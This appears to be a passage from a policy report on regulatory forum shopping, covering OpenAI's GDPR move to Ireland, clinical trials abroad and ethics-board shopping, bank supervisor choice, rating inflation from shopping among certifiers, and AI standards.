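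### Tax, language and staff

The privacy regulator cannot have been the main reason most large technology companies chose Ireland. Apple opened a factory there in 1980, and Google and Facebook had come to Dublin by 2009, years before the one-stop shop existed. Facebook argued under the EU's older privacy directive that only Irish law applied to it, so an Irish base already had some legal value, but the tax savings were probably worth far more.

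Amazon's choice of Luxembourg supports this explanation. Luxembourg also offered low taxes, but its privacy regulator was not lenient. In 2021 the regulator fined Amazon €746 million, then the largest fine under the GDPR. A Luxembourg court annulled the fine in March 2026 because the regulator had not assessed negligence, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Amazon seems to have chosen Luxembourg for its taxes rather than its privacy regulator.

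Language and staff also favour Ireland. Since Britain left the EU in 2020, Ireland and Malta have been the only member states with English as an official language. Companies in Dublin can hire from across the EU without visas, and new arrivals can recruit from thousands of people who have already worked for Google or Meta. These advantages are hard to measure separately from tax, because each company that came for the tax rate enlarged the pool of staff that attracts others.

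### ChatGPT, Italy and the move to Dublin

Frontier AI developers arrived later, when the one-stop shop was in place and Ireland's reputation was well known. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so at first every national authority could act against it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 20 March 2023 | A bug exposes some users' chat titles and payment details to others |
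| 23 March 2023 | OpenAI reports the breach to the Irish regulator |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI incorporates a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland |
| 30 March 2023 | Italy temporarily bans ChatGPT from processing Italians' data |
| 11 April 2023 | Italy agrees to suspend the ban if OpenAI meets a list of conditions |
| 26 January 2024 | Italy opens formal proceedings for a penalty |
| 15 February 2024 | Ireland recognises OpenAI Ireland as the company's EU establishment |
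| 2 November 2024 | Italy fines OpenAI €15 million |
| 18 March 2026 | A Rome court annuls the fine |

OpenAI responded to the ban within weeks by publishing a privacy notice, letting people opt out of having their data used for training, and introducing age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). Spain, Poland, France and several German states also investigated, and the Board set up a task force.

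On 15 February 2024 OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary the "controller" for users in the EEA, meaning the entity legally responsible for deciding how to use their data. Other authorities then sent their ChatGPT files to Dublin, but the Italian authority, the Garante, referred only the violations it considered still continuing and kept those it considered finished before that date. Its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) fined OpenAI for, among other things, training its models without first identifying a legal basis and failing to report the March 2023 breach to Italy. It also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

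OpenAI appealed on ten grounds, and the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) upheld the appeal on the first alone, that the Italian authority no longer had the power to decide. The GDPR has no explicit rule for a company that acquires an EU establishment in the middle of a case, so the court relied on a 2019 opinion of the Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. The Italian authority argued that the opinion concerned continuing violations. The judge replied that, by its own wording, the opinion deals "mainly" with those, which does not exclude finished ones. She added that an authority's power to act should not depend on first settling how long a violation lasted, since that belongs to the merits. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

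In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) argue that the judge's reasoning is unpersuasive because it explains why Italy lost its power over conduct in 2022 and 2023 but not how Ireland gained it, when OpenAI had no Irish establishment at the time. There may be no authority left that can punish what OpenAI did at the launch. Their example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which a dozen authorities are investigating in parallel because it has no EU establishment. Under the judge's reasoning, if DeepSeek obtained one a month before the first fine, every pending case would end.

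The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), expects Ireland to examine the substance of the case, so that the file "merely changes hands". The Board's opinion supports this reading, since it provides for the case to continue under the new lead authority. But the opinion isn't binding law, and Christakis and Monga's objection is about whether the GDPR gives that authority power over past conduct. A single judge issued the judgment at first instance, and Christakis and Monga suggest that the Court of Justice may need to settle the point.

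### What Ireland has done about AI training

Ireland's data protection regulator has restrained AI developers several times, mostly without fines. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause a plan to train models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. It also asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI models, which the Board adopted that December. Meta resumed the plan in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical measures to remove identifying data.

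Ireland's regulator was tougher on X, the social network whose posts helped to train the Grok chatbot. In August 2024 the regulator applied urgently to the Irish High Court to stop X using EU users' public posts for training. The Cross-Border Data Forum's article describes this as the first time a lead authority had used such powers in an AI case. X agreed to a permanent halt, and the proceedings ended in September. In November 2026, X also stopped training on information about third parties that its Grok Bot agent had gathered, after another request from the regulator, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026).

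These interventions changed what companies did with people's data, and came much faster than a fine would have. But they left few legal precedents, because a company that settles with its regulator avoids a ruling on whether its conduct was unlawful, and its competitors do not learn exactly where the limits are. As of March 2026, no authority other than Italy's had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

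### Was OpenAI's move forum shopping?

OpenAI clearly had a choice, since it could have set up its European headquarters in another country or stayed without one. Without an establishment, it was exposed to every authority at once, including one that had banned ChatGPT within ten days of a data breach, whereas an establishment in Dublin meant dealing mainly with a regulator that usually negotiates first and takes years to impose a fine. OpenAI chose Ireland and escaped a €15 million fine as a result. It is less certain that Ireland was more lenient than, say, France or Germany would have been as lead authority, because neither has issued a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

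The evidence on motive is mixed. PPC Land's account of the judgment notes that OpenAI incorporated the subsidiary four days after the breach, and that the court made no finding on intent. OpenAI told the Italian authority that it was already working on the Irish subsidiary before the breach. The ban came six days after the incorporation, so it cannot have prompted it. The formal proceedings of January 2024 cannot explain the change of controller either, because OpenAI had announced the change to its users in December 2023. But Italy had been investigating for most of a year by then, and any competent lawyer would have seen the benefit of a single lead authority.

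A company gets that benefit wherever in the EU it settles. Suppose each of the 30 authorities has a 3 percent chance of opening a case against a company in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60 percent. With a lead authority, the company faces one main investigator. Even if complaints from all over Europe raise that authority's chance of opening a case to 20 percent, the company is much safer. OpenAI therefore had a good reason to establish itself somewhere in the EU even if it expected no leniency from Ireland.

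OpenAI could have chosen Dublin for several reasons. It was making large losses in 2023, so a low tax on profits was worth little to it at first, but the English language and the supply of experienced staff were useful immediately. The documents establish the choice and its legal effect, but it is an inference that OpenAI chose Ireland because it expected gentler treatment, and a weaker inference than for Apple's tax arrangements. The next developer to make this choice will be harder to excuse, because lawyers now advertise the method. ADVANT Nctm describes the choice of country, and the speed of recognition there, as "a strategic lever for risk management".

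### New procedural rules from 2027

In November 2025 the EU adopted Regulation 2025/2518 on GDPR procedure, mainly to reduce delays. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases. The WhatsApp inquiry took about two years to reach that stage, so it would have needed the extension. The TikTok inquiry took more than three years and would have missed even the extended limit. The regulation also lets authorities resolve simple complaints early and gives them common criteria for deciding whether a cross-border complaint is admissible (Pingen, 2026, *New Regulation Speeds Up Handling of Cross-Border GDPR Complaints*).

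Companies will still be able to influence which authority leads their case, which they cannot do under the AI Office's central supervision. EUbusiness noted that the Commission's original proposal would not alter the roles of the lead authority, the other authorities or the Board. If the deadlines hold, companies should have less reason to choose a slow regulator, but they would still have reason to choose a lenient one. Critics of an earlier draft of the procedural regulation feared that it would create about ten types of procedure and slow enforcement further.

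The new rules apply from 2 April 2027. According to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*, they cover only investigations opened and complaints lodged after that date, so they set no deadline for the ChatGPT files that other authorities sent to Dublin in 2024.

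## Clinical trials: moving studies abroad and choosing ethics boards

OpenAI's move to Dublin changed its privacy regulator but not its customers. Drug companies can similarly run a clinical trial in another country and still sell the drug in the United States. They can also stay where they are and, if an ethics board rejects the study, submit it to another board. Trials abroad are common and well documented, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse to accept their results. Switching boards is much harder to observe, and no general US rule requires a company to disclose an earlier rejection.

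### How much testing happens abroad

In *Ethical and scientific implications of the globalization of clinical research*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Glickman, McHutchison and colleagues (2009) found that the 20 largest US drug companies were running a third of their trials entirely at foreign sites. An industry executive said a leading Indian hospital charged less than a tenth as much per patient record as a second-tier American one. Glickman and colleagues questioned whether local ethics boards could always protect participants, and whether the results would hold for Americans, since genes and environment affect how the body breaks down a drug.

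Riska reports in *Globalisering av klinisk forskning* that Ezekiel Emanuel, then head of bioethics at the US National Institutes of Health's hospital, thought the article too negative. He pointed to a trial in Costa Rica of a vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. That cancer is common there, so researchers had a good scientific reason to go, and Costa Ricans stood to benefit from the result.

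The most detailed count is in *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the US health department (HHS). It covers drugs and biologics (products such as vaccines that come from living material) that the FDA approved in fiscal year 2008. Of 121 applications with usable records, 97 contained foreign data, and 10 of those contained only foreign data. Foreign sites enrolled 78 percent of all participants, but a single Swedish trial with almost 83,000 people inflates that figure. For drugs alone, the share was 57 percent.

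China has since become the main destination. It hosted fewer than 8 percent of the world's trials in 2010, but by 2020 it had overtaken the United States in newly registered trials, according to BioSpace's *FDA Raises Bar for Foreign Site Inspections as China Trials Surge*. *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas*, from the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, cites research showing that the share of drug programmes originating in China rose from 8 percent in 2015 to 32 percent in 2024, while the US share fell from 48 to 37 percent. Much of the growth in Chinese trials is therefore not forum shopping, because it comes from Chinese companies testing their own drugs at home.

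### The FDA's conditions for foreign data

A sponsor, the company or institute responsible for a trial, must send the FDA its plan before testing a new drug on people in the United States. The FDA then has 30 days to stop the trial if the risks look unreasonable. A trial held wholly abroad needs no such filing, so a sponsor can avoid the FDA's advance review by moving the trial overseas. It deals with the FDA later, when it applies to sell the drug to Americans.

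Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026) sets out the conditions for the FDA to accept foreign trial data. An independent ethics committee must have approved the study before it began and kept it under review. Participants must have consented freely, and the sponsor must have documented their consent. The FDA must also be able to visit the site to check the data if it considers this necessary. If an application rests on foreign data alone, the sponsor must also show that the results apply to American patients and medical practice.

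In 2022 the FDA declined to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug from the Chinese company Innovent and its US partner Eli Lilly. The companies had tested it only in China, and only against chemotherapy alone, when many American patients were already receiving a newer combination. But the FDA does not reject data just because they come from China. In April 2025 it approved another cancer drug, penpulimab, based partly on a trial that took place only in China, after inspecting three of the trial's investigators.

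These conditions work like the sales trigger in the invented example of countries A and B, because the regulator of the market follows the product wherever the company tested it. Let S be what a sponsor saves by testing abroad, L what it loses if the FDA refuses the data, and q the added chance of a refusal. Moving the trial pays only if:

S > q × L

If moving a trial abroad saves $80 million and a refusal would cost $800 million in repeated trials and delayed sales, the expected loss cancels the saving once the move raises the chance of a refusal by 10 percentage points. So the FDA does not need to reject foreign data often, but sponsors must believe that it would notice a bad trial.

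In 2008 that belief rested on few visits. The Inspector General's figures for inspections of the doctors who ran the trials were:

| | US sites | Foreign sites |
|---|---|---|
| Trial sites | 5,459 | 6,485 |
| Inspections | 102 | 45 |
| Share inspected | 1.9% | 0.7% |

The FDA carried out no inspections in 52 of the 72 countries with trial sites, including Peru, which had 13,628 participants, the fourth-largest number of any country. Reviewers relied mainly on the sponsor's own statements for assurance that a trial had followed the rules.

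However, these percentages understate how closely the FDA checked any one drug. The 147 inspections averaged more than one per application, and inspectors preferred sites with many patients, where false data would do the most damage. A sponsor with fraudulent results at its largest site therefore faced a much higher than 0.7 percent chance of having that site inspected.

The conditions protect American patients better than they protect the people in the trials. The FDA usually inspects after the trial is over, and it may not know about an early trial abroad. If the drug fails, the sponsor never applies for approval, so the FDA has no occasion to inspect the trial. Only the local authorities can then protect the participants, and the sponsor may have chosen the country because those authorities are weak.

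### From the Declaration of Helsinki to good clinical practice

Until 2008, a foreign trial that the FDA had not reviewed in advance had to follow the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki on research ethics, or local law if that protected participants better. The FDA then replaced the Declaration with "good clinical practice", a standard for running trials and recording their results that the EU, Japan and the United States had developed together.

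The FDA made the change partly so that US requirements would not shift whenever a private association rewrote the Declaration. Good clinical practice also covers monitoring and record-keeping, which inspectors can check, in much more detail. Critics such as the consumer group Public Citizen replied that the FDA was dropping substantive protections. The Declaration's 2000 revision called for researchers to compare a new treatment with the best existing one, which left little room for placebos, and to give participants access to the best treatment after the trial. Good clinical practice mostly leaves such questions to the ethics committee.

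The critics were right that the change made it easier to run a trial abroad that an American board might refuse. If an effective drug exists but is not available locally, a local committee can approve a placebo group on the ground that participants lose no treatment they would otherwise have had. But the FDA's requirements for consent, independent review and data quality were at least as strict as before. The agency has also kept the standard current, adopting the latest international version in September 2025 (Sidley Austin, *US FDA's Adoption of ICH E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice*, 2025).

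### Pfizer's trial in Kano

In 1996, during a severe meningitis epidemic, the US company Pfizer tested its new antibiotic Trovan at a hospital in Kano, in northern Nigeria. It gave Trovan to about 100 children and an established drug, ceftriaxone, to about 100 others. Five children in the Trovan group and six in the other group died, and some survivors had lasting disabilities. Families later sued, alleging that Pfizer had not told them the treatment was experimental and had given the comparison group too low a dose. Pfizer denied wrongdoing and said the trial's death rate was lower than that of the epidemic as a whole, so the deaths alone do not show that the trial harmed anyone.

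Pfizer had a letter saying the hospital's ethics committee had approved the trial, but the hospital had no ethics committee when the trial began. The Nigerian doctor who led the trial locally later admitted that his office had written the letter afterwards and backdated it.

Pfizer had a plausible medical reason to run the trial in Kano, since it could not have found so many children with epidemic meningitis in the United States. But the lack of oversight in Kano also let it start within weeks and without ethics approval, which an American hospital would not have allowed. It is unproven whether Pfizer chose Kano partly because of the lack of oversight.

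The FDA's check worked for American patients but did not help the children in Kano. Its inspectors found discrepancies in the records, Pfizer withdrew its request to market Trovan for epidemic meningitis, and the FDA never approved the drug for children. The Kano families had to wait until January 2009 for a US appeals court to let their lawsuits proceed, on the ground that international law forbids medical experiments without consent. Pfizer settled with Kano's state government that year for $75 million. *Globalized Clinical Trials and Informed Consent* (Annas, 2009), which lists the ethical codes the court relied on, argues that conditions in developing countries had not improved since critics first raised the alarm more than a decade earlier.

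### Cheaper, faster or less closely watched?

Public Citizen's *The Ethical Implications of the Global Outsourcing of Clinical Research* (2013) attributes the appeal of developing countries to quicker, less expensive trials and minimal oversight. This does not work well as a general explanation of the Inspector General's figures. Western Europe, which is neither cheap nor lightly regulated, had 60 percent of the foreign sites in the 2008 applications. Central and South America had only 7 percent of the sites but 26 percent of the foreign participants, which suggests that sponsors went there to enrol many people quickly.

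Speed and light oversight are hard to separate because a shorter review is one way to make a trial faster. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the sponsor has notified the regulator, which does not assess the plan. A company that goes there to save time is choosing a lighter procedure, even if the ethics committee is excellent. Sponsors may also be looking for a more helpful regulator. An interviewee in Applied Clinical Trials (2026) said that some FDA divisions lack the experts to advise on new methods, which leads to conservative guidance and more halted trials, and pushes companies toward regulators in Europe, Britain, Japan and Canada.

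India's rule changes in 2013 come closer to an experiment. The country made sponsors pay compensation for injuries and deaths in trials, required ethics committees to register, and began to demand video recordings of consent. Its regulator approved about 500 trials in 2010, about 260 in 2012 and only about 100 in 2013, when the US National Institutes of Health also stopped some 40 studies there. This suggests that sponsors had come to India partly for its looser rules, as well as for its patients and low prices.

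But more than half of the fall came before the new rules, after scandals had made the regulator cautious. The figures count approvals, so they reflect the government's decisions as well as sponsors', and India's Supreme Court was pressing the government to re-examine trials it had already approved. The first compensation rule was also unusually broad, since a sponsor could owe money merely because a drug did not work. Officials later narrowed it, and approvals began to recover. India's experience shows that regulation affects where trials take place, but not that sponsors originally came because oversight was lax.

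On the four questions, sponsors clearly can choose where to run trials, and countries differ in strictness. Many sponsors choose the less strict option, at least for early trials. There is rarely evidence that they choose it because it is less strict, since cost and access to patients usually favor the same option.

### The FDA's new stance in 2026

US politicians and officials have begun to treat foreign trials as a way around American rules. After three deaths in gene therapy trials in China, two Republican members of Congress asked the FDA in August 2026 to reject data from Chinese sites it had not recently audited. The FDA's *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* (2026), in effect a reply from four senior officials, followed in September and holds trials "in Boston or Beijing" to the same standard. The officials promised more inspections, including of the earliest trials, and more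 publicity for what inspectors find. They said companies that rely on sites the FDA has been unable to inspect should "think again". An FDA representative told BioSpace that the aim was to remove any "perception or reality" that a company could cut corners by leaving the United States.

The statement does not adopt the ban the politicians wanted. Its effect depends on whether the host government lets inspectors in. According to Goodwin, some sites have offered access only on terms the FDA cannot accept, such as endorsing political principles unrelated to the inspection. In November 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP publicised a book excerpt on one such obstacle, under the title *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital* (2026). A host country that keeps inspectors out will lose trials if the FDA refuses data from closed sites, but will benefit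 from the secrecy if the FDA accepts the data.

The FDA is also trying to make moving trials abroad less attractive. It has launched a pilot scheme to review first tests in humans faster, and has proposed halving the application fee for drugs with at least one early trial based in the United States after 1 October 2027. The discount would save a company more than $2 million at recent rates, which matters to a small company but not to one that expects to save tens of millions abroad.

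### Taking a refused study to another ethics board

A sponsor can also seek a more lenient ethics board without leaving the country. In the United States, such a board, formally called an institutional review board, must approve a trial before it starts. Its members, of whom there are at least five, check that the risks are reasonable and that participants will understand what they are agreeing to. Most boards used to belong to universities and hospitals, but independent boards, which assess other organisations' studies for a fee, have taken on a growing share of reviews.

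The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998) reported "a few situations" in which sponsors or researchers who disliked one board's review had switched to another without telling it about the first. The Inspector General objected that the second board did not know about the earlier review, because the first board might have noticed a problem, such as a danger in the animal studies, that nobody on the second was qualified to see. The Inspector General did not object to second opinions themselves. A first board can be wrong, and a researcher should be able to contest its decision.

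Applying to several boards also makes a wrongful approval more likely. If each board has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous study, and the boards judge independently, a sponsor willing to try five of them has a 41 percent chance of getting the study approved.

The Inspector General recommended that sponsors and researchers disclose earlier reviews, and the FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2002) asked the public whether to require this. If only refusals had to be disclosed, the second board might defer to a well-known first board, even if the refusal was mistaken. If approvals had to be disclosed too, boards might have to write down their reasons for approving a study, which they generally did not have to do. It was also unclear how the FDA would discover that someone had not disclosed a review.

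*Under scrutiny* recounts that supporters of the proposal thought secrecy undercut public trust and left boards "operating in a vacuum". Opponents said there was no evidence of a problem. The FDA received 55 comments, most of them from people who had little or no first-hand knowledge of board shopping and did not think it significant. Many also feared extra work and delays. The HHS office responsible for protecting research participants had no reason to believe that shopping happened regularly in the studies it oversaw. The FDA withdrew the proposal in January 2006, concluding in *Institutional Review Boards* (2006) that board shopping either did not occur or was not serious enough to justify a rule.

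That conclusion was stronger than the evidence allowed. A board that receives a study after another board has refused it has no way of knowing about the refusal, so its members would truthfully report that they had never seen any shopping. Only the sponsor and the researcher know about both reviews, and they have little reason to disclose this. The FDA could fairly say that nobody had shown the practice to be common, but the proposed disclosure would have produced the evidence it was asking for.

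### The fictitious medical device

Three years later, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, tested how much boards differ. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how they invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a product to help women heal after surgery. The product matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The investigators looked for independent boards online, chose three that required little initial paperwork, and sent each the same vague study plan.

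Two boards asked questions that the investigators could not answer. One wanted the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan. A member of the other called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board, Coast, asked for little more than a consent form in simpler language. It accepted a claim that the FDA had cleared the device, which a search of the FDA's database would have shown to be false. Its seven members unanimously approved the study as "probably very safe". Coast had approved all 356 studies it reviewed over five years, according to PharmaTimes' *IRB system flaws exposed at US Congressional hearing*. It announced in April 2009 that it would close.

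GAO also set up a fake ethics board, which used a mailbox as its office and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a study involving invasive surgery, and five more companies enquired. HHS registered the board, then accepted it as the ethics reviewer for the invented device company. Three HHS employees handled about 300 board registrations and 300 such applications from researchers each month.

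The test shows that a sponsor could choose its board and that boards differed enormously in strictness, which answers two of the four questions. It is weaker evidence about what real sponsors do, because the investigators lied about the device and sent the plan to all three boards rather than moving on after a refusal. They had also picked boards with light paperwork, so the approval rate of one in three can't be generalized. The company that answered the advertisement comes closer to showing that sponsors want leniency, but it may have wanted only speed.

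Sponsors now have fewer independent boards to choose from. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* traces the mergers that created Advarra, a large review board company. But each choice can matter more, because federal rules have required most federally funded studies at several US sites to use a single board since 2020. Before that, each hospital's board could refuse a study for its own patients.

### Ethics boards and AI testers

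Choosing an ethics board is more like choosing who tests an AI model than moving a trial abroad is. In both cases the product and its market stay the same, and the company decides who examines it. A sponsor can take a refused study to another board without mentioning the refusal, and a developer that receives a worrying result could do the same with another tester.

The comparison with AI testing is imperfect because a clinical trial cannot lawfully begin without an ethics board's approval, while testing by CAISI and UK AISI is voluntary. An AI developer therefore has less need to shop for a lenient tester than a drug company has to shop for a lenient board. Testers also examine the model itself, while the boards in GAO's test saw only documents, so a tester would be harder to fool with a forged licence and an invented animal study.

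Running a trial abroad is more like training a model abroad. The FDA can limit the advantage of going abroad because it must approve any new drug before it is sold in the United States, and it can demand evidence about how the company tested the drug. No US regulator has that power over frontier models in general, so a developer that moved its training or safety testing abroad would not face an equivalent check before selling its models in the United States.

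## Choosing a supervisor, a certifier or a standards body

If an ethics board refuses a drug company's study, the company can take it to another board by moving only paperwork. US banks can change supervisors almost as easily, and bond issuers and technology companies can choose who certifies their products. Frontier AI developers have had few certifiers to choose from so far, but in 2026 several US states passed laws meant to create more.

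### One bank, two supervisors

A supervisor that gives good ratings may be lenient, or its banks may be sound. The US system offers a way to tell, because two supervisors take turns examining each state-chartered bank, and the bank has no say in whose turn it is. One is the state's own supervisor, and the other is either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Examinations come every 12 or 18 months, depending on the bank's size and condition, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

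*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that two supervisors gave the same banks. Examiners score a bank from 1 (soundest) to 5, based on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The main sample covered 1996 to 2010 and included banks with less than $10 billion in assets and ratings of 3 or better. Because both supervisors apply the same rules and the study compares their ratings of the same bank, a consistent gap comes from the supervisors rather than the banks.

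Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and the states undid some of these downgrades by upgrading more often. Under federal supervision, the same banks also reported worse assets, higher capital ratios and lower returns. A change of examiner does not itself make loans worse, so federal examiners were probably making banks admit losses that state examiners had let pass. Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and banks repaid less of their government assistance.

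The cause is less clear. In a 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues attributed part of the difference between states to regulatory capture, the industry's influence over its supervisors. In the 2014 published version, they found no support for explanations based on supervisors' self-interest, such as hopes of a job at a bank. They pointed instead to the greater weight some supervisors give to the local economy and, to some extent, to differences in resources. A supervisor can therefore be lenient for respectable reasons, such as wanting to keep credit available in a town with one bank.

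The study shows how far two authorities can differ while applying identical rules. It does not show that any bank shopped for a supervisor, because the fixed schedule prevented that. But a bank can choose its charter, and a bank with a national charter is supervised by a single federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. In 2012, 1,333 banks had national charters and about 5,000 had state charters. State charters usually cost less in fees, so their popularity is poor evidence that banks were seeking leniency.

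Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found in 2014 that US bank supervisors gave better ratings to banks that had just switched to them than to similar banks they already supervised. Since 2010, federal law has largely barred a bank from changing its charter, and so its supervisor, while it is under an enforcement order.

### AIG and the Office of Thrift Supervision

An agency funded by fees from the firms it supervises has a reason to attract more of them. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which supervised US savings banks and their parent companies, was funded this way. In 1999 it let AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, set up a small savings bank, and so became the supervisor of the whole AIG group, which later had about $1 trillion in assets.

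One AIG unit, Financial Products, sold credit default swaps, contracts that promised to cover losses on securities other firms held. By the end of 2007, these swaps covered more than $500 billion of assets, including about $78 billion of complex securities tied mostly to mortgages. When the mortgage securities lost value, AIG owed collateral it could not raise. The Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion in September 2008, and the government's total commitments eventually reached $182 billion.

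AIG could instead have bought an ordinary commercial bank, which would have brought it under the Federal Reserve. Owning the savings bank also helped it in Europe. EU rules required foreign financial groups to have a home supervisor equivalent to an EU one, and in 2007 the French banking authority accepted the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) as equivalent. This was recognition in the sense used here, and the OTS received it despite being a weak supervisor.

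It is doubtful that AIG chose the OTS because it was weak. Without the savings bank, AIG would have had no federal supervisor for the group, only state insurance regulators for its separate companies. Countrywide, then the largest US mortgage lender, is a clearer case. It gave up its national bank charter in March 2007 and moved to the OTS. Executives who had taken part in the talks told the *Washington Post* in 2008 that the OTS had presented itself as less antagonistic than Countrywide's existing regulator, and that Countrywide's chief executive preferred that. Their account is evidence of motive, which is needed to answer the fourth question and is usually missing in cases of forum shopping.

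Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and other agencies took over its work in July 2011. The OTS had also supervised IndyMac and Washington Mutual, two of the largest lenders to fail in the crisis.

### The best of several honest ratings

Choice can inflate ratings even if every certifier is honest and right on average. Suppose each rating contains a random error with standard deviation σ, and a company asks two certifiers but publishes only the better rating. The published rating will tend to be too high.

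The better of two ratings equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is correct on average, so the expected inflation is half the expected gap. If the errors e₁ and e₂ are independent and follow a normal distribution, this comes to:

Expected inflation = ½ × E|e₁ − e₂| = σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ

The highest of three certifiers' scores exceeds the score a product deserves by 0.85σ on average, and the highest of five exceeds it by 1.16σ. If σ is 10 points on a 100-point safety scale, a developer whose product deserves 60 will publish an average score of 65.6 after trying two certifiers and 68.5 after trying three, even though nobody has lied or lowered a standard.

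The inflation grows with σ, so companies gain most from shopping where testing methods are immature, as they are for AI. It shrinks if certifiers tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. A company gains little from trying several certifiers that all use the same test, but a flaw in that test affects every certificate.

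Buyers who know how many ratings a company obtained can correct for the inflation, so the harm depends on secrecy. Credit ratings provide a test of whether buyers allow for opinions that issuers kept hidden. Before the financial crisis, an issuer of mortgage-backed securities could ask several rating agencies for a preliminary opinion and pay only for the ones it wanted to publish. Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan examined these securities in *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* (2016). Issuers sold them in slices, some of which took losses before others. If issuers had hidden bad opinions, a slice with only one published rating should have been riskier than its rating implied.

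Among slices rated below AAA, those with one rating lost more than those with several. The interest rate at issuance also predicted later losses on the single-rated slices but not on the others, which suggests that investors had suspected the shopping and demanded a higher return for it. Investors were partly protected because they were professionals who could count the ratings on a prospectus.

Shopping also seems to change how certifiers behave. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as the rating agency Fitch took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less accurately. The arithmetic above assumes that certifiers stay honest, so it gives a lower bound when they compete for clients.

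### Weak products and strict certifiers

A company does not always gain by choosing the laxest certifier, because a certificate has to convince somebody. In Lerner and Tirole's model, certifiers differ in how much they sympathise with a technology's owner relative to its users, and users know what kind of certifier endorsed the technology when they decide whether to adopt it.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the result. Users already know part of a technology's value to them, called a. The rest, b, is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10, and only the certifier can discover it. A certifier endorses the technology if b is at least t, so a stricter certifier has a higher t. Users adopt an endorsed technology if its expected value is not negative:

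a + (t + 10)/2 ≥ 0

The owner wants the laxest certifier that still satisfies this condition. If a is −2, a certifier with t at −6 satisfies it, and the technology has an 80 percent chance of endorsement. If a is −6, users would ignore that certifier's approval, so the owner needs one with t at 2, and the chance of endorsement falls to 40 percent. The owner of a weaker technology must therefore choose a stricter certifier or make a concession to users, such as a lower royalty. A concession worth 4 would raise a from −6 to −2, and the laxer certifier would again be enough.

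Chiao, Lerner and Tirole tested these predictions on the procedures of standards bodies in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (2005, final version 2007). Better standards tended to go to bodies that were friendlier to the owners of technology. Those bodies also demanded fewer concessions, such as promises about licensing terms. Both results fit the model, but they are correlations, and friendly bodies might also attract good technology because they are pleasant to work with.

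For AI, the model implies that a developer that is little known or has just had a serious accident may want a demanding auditor to win over customers such as hospitals and banks, while a developer that customers already trust can choose a friendly one. This is a concern because the most trusted developers may also have the most capable AI systems.

Another assumption of the model is that a certificate is valuable only because users believe it. This was not true of credit ratings. Banking rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, so an AAA rating was valuable even to a buyer who doubted it. Users also do not always bear the harm. A company that buys an AI model to write software may care little whether the model could also help a stranger make a biological weapon, so it may not insist on a certifier that checks for this.

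### What existing AI standards certify

No established standard certifies that a frontier model is safe. The three best known were written for other purposes.

The EU's AI Act relies on "harmonised standards", which the European Commission requested in 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two organisations that bring together Europe's national standards bodies. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and can then list it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation published by the Council of the EU, ties these standards to the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They do not establish whether the general-purpose model underneath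 is safe. The EU uses the Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

The standards are also late. They were due in August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported in April of that year that they would slip to 2026. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted measures that their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The new target was the fourth quarter of 2026, after which the Commission would still have to review the standards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, partly because the standards were not ready.

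Companies that dislike a law can benefit when its standards are late, but there is an innocent explanation for this delay. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality, describes heated disputes among hundreds of experts over working methods and who may take part. He attributes these to a real tension between meeting the deadline and writing sound standards that most participants can accept.

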